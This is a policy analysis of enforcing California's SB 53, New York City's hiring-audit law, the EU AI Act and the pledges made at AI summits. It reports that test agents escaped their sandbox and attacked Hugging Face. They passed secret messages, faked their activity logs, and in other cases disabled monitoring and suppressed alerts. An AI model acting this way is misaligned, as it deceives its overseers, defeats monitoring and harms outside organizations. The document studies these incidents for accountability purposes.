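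Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex accusation

In SB 53's second month in force, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying risks. The Midas Project pointed out that the framework required safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI seemed to have released the model without those safeguards.

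*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The company called its framework "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that combine high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone over long periods). Its tests and internal safety advisers had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which had sponsored the law, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

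The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. An outsider can't tell from this whether officials looked into the accusation and rejected it or never looked into it.

Before 2026, the attorney general could already sue a company for breaking a promise like this under general laws against deceptive business practices, but he would probably have had to show that the promise misled people. SB 53 improves on this by making failure to follow a published framework a violation in itself. However, if ambiguity is a good defence, companies have reason to prefer vague frameworks to precise ones. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the law set a very low floor: adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", change it when necessary, and don't violate it or lie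 about it. The attorney general could raise that floor a little without fining anyone, by announcing how his office will read a commitment with two plausible meanings.

### The break-in

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack. Their usual safety filters were switched off, and the test environment was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out of that environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to get information that would help them with the test.

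According to the state's later lawsuit, about 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, and Hugging Face said they accessed five customer datasets (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI has said it learned what had happened only after Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. They found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reported. OpenAI had limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. By the end of August, the public's knowledge of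 the break-in came from the victim, OpenAI and investigators to whom OpenAI had given access.

### Four kinds of reportable incident

SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights (the files that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this leads to death or injury.
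- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

Arnold and Llerena rule out every category of reportable incident except deception, because the others require actual harm and the break-in injured nobody. The most surprising exclusion is loss of control. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents, but a developer only has to report that once someone is hurt, and by then the state may well have already heard about it.

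An incident must satisfy all three parts of the deception category to qualify. The table gives the arguments about each part, mostly from Arnold and Llerena.

| Part | Why the break-in might satisfy it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and later tried to use what they stole | They may simply have used every available means of solving the task |
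| Not in an evaluation designed to elicit it | OpenAI meant to measure hacking in a sealed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company | It happened during a test of hacking ability |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents attacked a company without instructions from a person | The damage was small and a long way from mass injury or a $1 billion loss |

In July, Arnold and Llerena noted that nobody had said publicly whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. The argument that they did has since become stronger, because faking an activity log is hard to describe as anything but deception.

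KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the evaluation exclusion more broadly than Arnold and Llerena do, reporting that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's wording favours Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading, because it excludes an evaluation designed to elicit deception against the developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to elicit hacking. If the exclusion covered anything that went wrong during any test, the state would hear very little about models before their release.

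The remaining requirement is catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy. They argue that the agents' hacking skills make worse outcomes possible, but that most improvements in AI do too. Someone who wanted the law to apply could answer that it counts a serious cyberattack without human oversight as one route to catastrophe, and that this attack was a small example. SB 53 gives no measure of a "material" increase in risk, so a company and a regulator could disagree in good faith about what qualifies.

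Having to satisfy every part makes a report much less likely. Suppose a lawyer gave the break-in an 80 percent chance of counting as deception, a 70 percent chance of falling outside the evaluation exclusion and a 40 percent chance of showing increased catastrophic risk. If these were independent, the duty to report would have about a 22 percent chance of applying. Arnold and Llerena also object that a company has to work out whether there was deception and how much the risk rose before it knows whether it must report, even though reports are meant to help the state find out such things.

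The same problem exists in New York and Illinois, whose laws define a critical safety incident in the same terms as SB 53. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. An advocate could count three states with mandatory incident reporting, but an incident that falls outside one law's definition will probably fall outside the other two.

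### "Did not meet the threshold"

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI and the outside investigators published their full accounts more than two weeks later, so the evidence about the faked logs was not yet public when he spoke. Mission Local later reported that SB 53 hadn't covered several other incidents either, including cases at Anthropic and Meta and one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

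A spokesperson for the office defended the narrow rule to Mission Local, saying the law was not meant to make AI companies report all cybersecurity incidents. That is reasonable, since reports about every stolen password would teach the office little about AI. But the state could widen the rule without covering every incident. Arnold and Llerena would add model theft and loss of control, whether or not anyone gets hurt, along with unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities or security failures. They think the rule can be this broad because the reports are so short.

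The state could probably handle the reports too. OpenAI has since admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the attorney general. If five companies each reported 80 incidents a year, and an official spent half a day on each report, the work would take 200 days, or about one full-time job. Serious incidents would take much longer, but the state should want to spend time on those.

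Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly committee chair who said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, also said there that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. Legislators had therefore accepted a reporting duty that covered nothing companies were then known to be doing. Such a duty can be sensible if somebody lowers the threshold as the technology improves, but the threshold stayed the same even though the agents' abilities changed within a year.

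Her doubt about compliance applies to some duties more than others. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework and a report on its latest model. Incident reports and internal-risk summaries go to the emergency office in confidence, so outsiders can't tell a company that had nothing to report from one that kept quiet. The office could resolve much of the doubt by publishing how many reports and summaries it has received, and from how many companies. SB 53 requires it to publish an anonymized report on critical safety incidents every year from January 2027, but if the office keeps the view it took in August, it won't have to include the Hugging Face break-in.

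### The attorney general uses older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the break-in in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

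The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. Neither the title page nor the opening paragraphs, where Attorney General Bonta lays out the case, mention SB 53.

SB 53 could still matter in court. Violating another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which would violate SB 53 if those policies are part of a published framework. But the laws on the complaint's title page are decades older than SB 53, and he could probably have brought much the same case without it.

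The older laws have practical advantages. They let a court order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, while SB 53 relies on fines. Bonta also doesn't have to argue that the break-in met a reporting threshold, which another state office has already said it did not meet. But the fines may be smaller. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and Bonta has sued two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both of them, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The total could be far larger if the court counted each customer OpenAI misled as a separate violation.

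Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged the 80-odd incidents to his investigators but had disclosed only 27 to the public. He also accuses the company of stonewalling by answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested these allegations, and the two counts may be based on different definitions of an incident.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with the attorney general's office. The reply quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) was general and did not explain the gap between 80 and 27.

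Pusateri has a point about the other labs. Four days earlier, a group of advocacy organizations had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as a false report to the Philadelphia police and an agent that got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. The groups also sued under the Unfair Competition Law. They could not have sought penalties under SB 53, which only the attorney general can seek.

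The state learned about the 80 incidents after Hugging Face noticed an attack and disclosed it, OpenAI then admitted responsibility, and Bonta opened an investigation with subpoenas. A reporting duty should give officials this kind of information without a victim having to come forward first. Nothing on the public record suggests that SB 53's duty did so here.

One of Bonta's other examples may fit the deception category better than the break-in does, because it directly concerns monitoring. OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. Since the agents were in internal use, the exclusion for evaluations might not apply. If the behaviour also showed a material increase in catastrophic risk, OpenAI had 15 days to tell the emergency office. The public can't know whether it did, because the reports are confidential.

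### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

In July Senator Scott Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was a strong law. In September he told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". Wiener wrote both bills and was running for Congress, so he had reason to present the veto of SB 1047 as a mistake, but the bill's text mostly supports his claim.

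SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Its definition of an incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Both fit the break-in well, and neither depends on injury or deception. The definition also had no exclusion for evaluations. The incident did have to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, which OpenAI could have disputed, much as it could dispute the catastrophic-risk part of SB 53's definition. Still, a duty to report looks considerably more likely under SB 1047 than under SB 53.

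The case that the bill would have prevented the break-in is weaker. Its bar on dangerous models exempted training and reasonable evaluation. The shutdown capability would have helped only if OpenAI had known something was wrong, and the company says it didn't know for days. The audits had the best chance, because an outside auditor in the first half of 2026 might have found weaknesses in the testing environment or asked about the irregular activity in May. But a yearly audit could have missed both, especially if the auditor mostly checked documents.

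A former OpenAI employee who supported SB 1047 told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by, "very roughly", two years. The audit dates are consistent with that estimate, since the Illinois audits will start two years after SB 1047's would have. Under SB 1047, California might by now have had a first round of audits, and their mistakes, to learn from.

Eight of California's members of Congress intervened against SB 1047 in 2024, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local after the break-in that they did not regret intervening. Khanna said that AI was better regulated at the federal level. He may be right, but Congress had passed no such law by then, so the realistic alternative to SB 1047 in 2026 was SB 53.

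### The defence of SB 53

Nobody who wrote SB 53 promised that it would stop an incident like this one. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature says that the aim is "to create more transparency" and that safety will also depend on developers taking due care. It expects further legislation if smaller or less advanced developers come to pose catastrophic risks. Newsom's office similarly defended the law to Mission Local, saying it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend updates to the law every year.

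The fullest defence of SB 53 is in the Carnegie Endowment's implementation report of November 2026. Ziosi calls the approach "trust but verify". Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report also describes SB 53 as a first step and says California still has to make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's writers, co-led the working group that first outlined the approach for Newsom. His role makes the report's favourable view of the law unsurprising and its concession about incidents more persuasive.

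So far California has trusted OpenAI's claims more than it has verified them. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, OpenAI wrote the framework, interpreted it and tested whether the model came under it. After the break-in, OpenAI decided which days the outside investigators could study. The attorney general has tried to check the company's claims, but with subpoenas and laws that he would have had without SB 53.

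SB 53 helped improve the debate that followed the break-in, because officials had a definition to apply and critics could show which words had excluded the incident. Without the law, legislators would probably have spent the autumn arguing about whether companies should report incidents at all. Amending a trigger is easier than creating a reporting system, and the emergency office already has a portal where companies and members of the public can send reports. This advantage matters only if the legislature amends the trigger. If the same wording excluded a second break-in, the failure would be much harder to excuse as a lesson.

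OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California for a stronger law that would require monitoring of models during development and tougher cybersecurity throughout. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies because smaller ones would struggle to pay for them. Applying the new duties only to companies above the $500 million revenue threshold would prevent much of this. OpenAI would still have an advantage over other large companies. It says its new safeguards have already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so a legal requirement would add relatively little to its costs while making its rivals spend money too.

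OpenAI's request for a stricter law is good evidence that such a law has become easier to pass, but weak evidence that SB 53 made the company more careful, because OpenAI made the request a month after disclosing that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. A safeguard OpenAI added before July to follow its published framework would be much stronger evidence of the law's effect.

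## Who enforces AI rules, and how often

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 under laws much older than SB 53. Other AI laws also have short enforcement records. Researchers and auditors have closely studied one of them, a New York City law that covers hiring software rather than catastrophic risks. The EU has much stronger powers over the companies that build the most capable models, but by December 2026 it had held those powers for only four months.

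An enforcement body needs the legal authority to demand evidence and punish violations, staff who can judge the evidence, and some way to learn about violations that companies would rather hide. Its penalties also have to be large enough to affect what companies do. A regulator that lacks either the staff to read companies' documents or the right to see them will probably fine very few companies, even if it can impose huge fines.

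### When a fine is large enough

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the penalty it expects for breaking the rule is larger than what it would gain:

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the regulator catches and fines the company, F is the fine and G is the gain from breaking the rule.

The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Suppose a developer has $20 billion in revenue, an invented but plausible figure, so that 3 percent is $600 million. If it could make an extra $100 million by skipping a required risk assessment and releasing a model a month early, the maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of paying that fine were above 100/600, or about 17 percent.

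That chance depends on whether the regulator notices the violation, proves it and chooses a fine over a milder response. If the chances of those steps are 50, 60 and 50 percent, p is 15 percent. The expected penalty is then $90 million, so the developer still gains by breaking the rule. Raising the chance of noticing from 50 to 70 percent would lift the expected penalty to $126 million, enough to remove that gain. But regulators don't always impose the maximum fine. If the developer expected half of it, p would have to exceed 33 percent to deter the violation.

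The same developer would have much less to fear from the American state laws.

| Law | Maximum fine for this developer | Chance of a fine needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 17% |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million each | Over 100% |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million each | Over 100% |

A required chance above 100 percent means a single fine could not deter this developer even if the state were certain to catch it. California would have to prove more than 100 separate violations before the fines exceeded the gain.

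Besides fining developers, the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If European customers supplied a fifth of our developer's revenue, two months off the market would cost it about $667 million in sales, more than the maximum fine. The Commission would probably hesitate to do this, because European businesses would lose the model too. Companies also worry about bad publicity, lawsuits and staff who resign in protest. A law with small fines may therefore still have an effect, but that effect has to come from something other than the fines.

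### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 bars New York City employers from using certain automated tools to hire or promote people unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the audit on their websites and tell applicants about the tools. The city enacted the law in late 2021, but its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection delayed the start twice, and the duties began in July 2023.

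A few months later, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (2024), the resulting study, counted 18 employers with a posted audit and 13 with a notice to applicants. The result was similar among the 267 employers that had vacancies in the city at the time, of which 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

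Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so the study doesn't show that about 95 percent of them were breaking it. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool's score meets that test if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a person's decision. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them would need an audit.

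An employer with no posted audit might be violating the law, might not use such a tool, or might use one that it considers outside the law's scope. The researchers called this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count only the employers that comply. When the researchers emailed the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them, which nobody outside those companies could easily check.

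Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found 116. The city kept no public collection of audits, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared. The researchers found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. Not all of that software falls under the law, so we can't tell from the gap how many companies were violating it.

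The audits that employers did post look suspiciously good. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.8, and US regulators generally treat anything lower as a sign of possible discrimination. *Null Compliance* found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386 measurements. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

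Those clients may have made a sensible choice for themselves. The penalty for not posting is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. An employer that posts a bad result gives evidence to federal regulators and to rejected applicants who might sue, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the penalty. In the formula, G includes the lawsuits that an employer avoids by not posting. The law therefore made compliance expensive for the employers with the worst tools, the ones it was most important to reach.

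The city was also unlikely to catch them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

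If all 17 were real violations, the department caught about one in 17, or 6 percent. An employer facing the yearly maximum of $547,500 would then expect to pay about $32,000, and only if the department reviewed its case. The true rate could be higher, because the Comptroller called the problems potential and some might not have been violations. According to DLA Piper, the reviews covered audits that companies had posted. If so, an employer that posted nothing may have been less likely to be caught than one that posted a flawed audit.

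The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but applicants rarely know whether a program has screened them out. *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints as of its publication. People who wanted to complain might not have reached the right office, since 75 percent of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never got to the department. The department also didn't use its own enforcement workbook or consult technical experts elsewhere in city government. It has since agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include training staff and asking companies to demonstrate their tools.

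### The EU's first requests

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models and have a copyright policy. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk. These duties began on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines.

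The EU's AI Office has far more authority than New York's department, but few staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began. Within a month, the Commission had demanded information from "dozens" of companies, according to *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (Boursorama, 2026). Even if "dozens" meant only 24, the unit would have had one and a half people per company to read the answers, test the models and follow up on incidents. Other parts of the AI Office can presumably help, especially on copyright, but a leading developer can easily assign more people to answering the questions than the unit can assign to checking the answers.

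The office did start quickly, sending its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Developers of systemic-risk models also got questions about their additional duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The requests showed that the office now expected companies to have their documents ready.

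Many of those documents follow a code of practice, which turns the Act's broad duties into more specific commitments. A developer can sign the code or show that it meets the same duties in another way. The code makes enforcement easier because officials can compare a company's conduct with a written commitment instead of first arguing about what "reduce systemic risk" means. But they can't tell from the code whether the company's account of its conduct is true. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three advocacy groups complained to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself.

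The AI Office's first hard case involved OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an incident in which Anthropic's Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent further requests in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). According to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

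These are good questions, and California's emergency office had no comparable answers when it decided that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". But the EU has a problem too, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act reaches that far (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If they are right, the size of the maximum fine hardly matters for incidents like these, because p would be close to zero.

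Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could begin that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, the Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So Regnier was premature when he said in September that the AI Act was "fully enforced". There was no public record of a fine under the rules for general-purpose models, and the Act's high-risk rules had not started to apply.

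### National authorities

National authorities, not the AI Office, will enforce most of those high-risk rules when they begin in December 2027, and many countries have been slow to prepare. Each of the 27 member states had until 2 August 2025 to set up a single point of contact for its regulators. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission that they had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

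Some countries may have chosen an authority without notifying the Commission, so eight could be an underestimate. It could also overstate readiness, because a country can name a contact point without providing money or technical staff. New York City had an enforcement agency from the day its law took effect, and the agency still missed most of the problems it could have found.

The postponement of the high-risk rules gives the remaining countries more time, which they will need because regulators will have documents to deal with as soon as the rules start. For example, some organizations that use high-risk systems must assess how those systems affect people's fundamental rights and send the results to a national authority. Before the rules start, it would be useful to count the countries whose authority has a budget and has hired people who can read such an assessment, since the number of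 contact points is weak evidence of either.

### What a low number of fines means

A regulator that has issued few fines can argue that companies are obeying the law, or that it fixes problems without fines, which is often better for everyone. A company may correct a fault within days of a call from an official, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent, but might fight a fine in court for years.

*Null Compliance* reports that one employer said it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City because of Local Law 144, though it still used them elsewhere. Counts of fines or posted audits would miss this change in conduct. The change doesn't necessarily help applicants, since the people who replaced the software may be biased too, and no law makes the employer audit them.

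But a regulator that doesn't look for violations will also impose few fines. To tell these cases apart, we first need to know how many companies the regulator has inspected and how good the inspections were. Suppose a fifth of companies are breaking a rule, and a regulator inspects some companies at random. The table gives the chance that it finds no violations. The 90 percent is invented, and the 6 percent is the rough rate from New York.

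| Companies inspected | If each inspection catches 90% of violations | If each inspection catches 6% of violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 37% | 94% |
| 20 | 2% | 79% |

A regulator that thoroughly inspects 20 companies and finds no violations has good evidence that fewer than a fifth of companies are breaking the rule. Poor inspections would provide almost no evidence, even though the regulator could report the result in the same words.

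Outsiders can measure how good the inspections are by repeating some of them. The Comptroller's staff needed only 32 cases to show that the city's reviews were unreliable. A funder could pay for similar checks of the safety frameworks and model reports that companies publish under SB 53. In the EU, an official auditor would have to do this because companies' replies to the AI Office are not public. If repeat inspections, journalists, victims or whistleblowers keep revealing serious violations that the regulator missed, the lack of fines is unlikely to be due to good compliance.

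Quiet correction should also leave a record, at least inside the agency, of the specific changes officials asked for and when companies made them. The agency could publish how many changes it asked for and how many of them companies made. The table shows what we would expect to see under each explanation for a low number of fines.

| Evidence | Good compliance | Quiet correction | Inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
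| Thorough inspections | Many | Many | Few or none |
| Violations found by outsiders | Few | Some, mostly fixed | Many, mostly unfixed |
| Corrections requested or ordered | Few | Many | Few or none |

New York City fits the last column best, even though its department carried out some reviews. California is harder to place because the Midas Project's unanswered accusation against OpenAI isn't enough to show that the state failed to act, but the state has published nothing to suggest it has acted.

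It is too early to tell whether the EU's AI Office is getting companies to correct problems quietly or failing to act. The office has sent many requests, which is more than New York's department did on its own initiative, but a request is only the start of an inspection. The office has asked what OpenAI and Anthropic have changed since the summer, and the answers could provide evidence of quiet correction if the Commission publishes some of them. If by August 2027, a year after the powers began, there have been no proceedings, no ordered corrections and no public account of what the companies changed, inaction will be the most likely explanation.

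## Summit declarations and voluntary pledges

Nobody can fine a government or a company for breaking a promise it made at an AI summit, whereas the EU's AI Office can fine a company that breaks the AI Act. Governments have held four of these summits since 2023, and each ended with a declaration that an advocate could count as a milestone. In most sentences of these declarations, governments only affirm, recognize or encourage something, so there is no promise to break. But each summit also produced at least one promise that an outsider can check.

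| Summit | Who backed the main declaration | A checkable promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Meet again in 2024 | Kept in May 2024 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 16 companies to publish safety frameworks by the next summit | Six to ten did, depending on the test |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Launch an observatory on AI's energy use on 10 April 2025 | Kept |
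| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and international organizations | Companies to publish data on how people use their AI | Some already did |

### From safety to impact

The first summit, Britain's AI Safety Summit, produced *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories, including the US and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and resolved to support a research network on AI safety and to meet again the next year. Chambers (2023) reported that South Korea would co-host a virtual summit within six months, which it did about three weeks late. Ministers also told the UK Parliament that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report on advanced AI. An interim version appeared in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. These promises were fairly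 easy to keep because governments can hold a meeting and commission a report without any AI developer changing what it does.

Fewer governments signed the leaders' text in Seoul. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the EU as backing it, and 27 countries and the EU as backing a second statement by ministers. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* does not list China among the ministerial signatories, although Zhipu, a Chinese developer, signed a separate pledge for companies. The UK government said that governments also "set the ambition of developing proposals" on risk thresholds to discuss before the Paris summit. It is hard to see how anyone could break such a promise, and the Paris declaration set no thresholds.

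The declaration from the AI Action Summit in Paris was mainly about access to AI and its effect on the environment. Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reported that discussion of AI's risks was sidelined. China signed, but the US and the UK declined, and US Vice President JD Vance warned of "excessive regulation", according to DW (2025). The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 signing countries on the day, and the total later reached 61. The easiest promise to check came from the head of the International Energy Agency, who said the agency would launch an observatory on AI and energy on 10 April, Climate Action reported. The agency launched it that day.

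We can't infer much about safety from Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration. The declaration contained little about severe risks, and the British government kept funding its own institute to test for them.

By the time of India's AI Impact Summit, the US was signing summit declarations again. On the Friday, the White House official Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to TIME. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by late Saturday the US had endorsed the declaration, along with China and most of the other participants. The endorsement did not contradict Kratsios's statement, because the declaration was non-binding.

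In New Delhi, leading developers voluntarily committed to publish anonymized data on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in languages other than English. Anyone can check the first commitment by looking for the data, but to check the second, an outsider would need to know how much testing each company did before. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, complained to Nolan that risks such as loss of control came up constantly in the corridors but "didn't make it to the official outcome".

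Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* describes how the summits' purpose shifted steadily from existential risk at Bletchley to "diffusion, adoption, and development outcomes" in New Delhi. Many governments, especially in poorer countries, would consider that an improvement. But the number of signatories tripled between the first summit and the fourth while the safety content shrank, so a funder who counted signatories to measure progress on catastrophic risk would have been misled.

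### The Seoul deadline

Companies made the summits' most demanding promise. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced by AGORA, 2024), 16 developers agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit. They also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

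The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 companies when the deadline passed on 10 February 2025 and found that ten had not fulfilled the whole pledge. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025), summarizes the Midas Project's tracker as showing that six companies complied, four partly complied and six fell short.

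The research group METR's record is more generous because it lists whether a framework exists without grading it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists ten of the original 16 companies as having published one. Meta and xAI are on that list, for example, but the Midas Project found that their frameworks left out parts of what the companies had promised. Four more companies joined the pledge after Seoul, and two of them have published frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the remaining eight of the 20 as having broken their promise, including all three Chinese signatories.

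The share of companies that kept the Seoul promise is therefore 38 percent (six of 16), 63 percent (ten of 16) or 60 percent (12 of 20), depending on whose count is used. I put more weight on which companies published frameworks than on any of these percentages. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have one, and most of the companies without one were some way behind them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. These figures don't measure how much of the Seoul pledge each company kept, because the criteria require much more than the companies promised.

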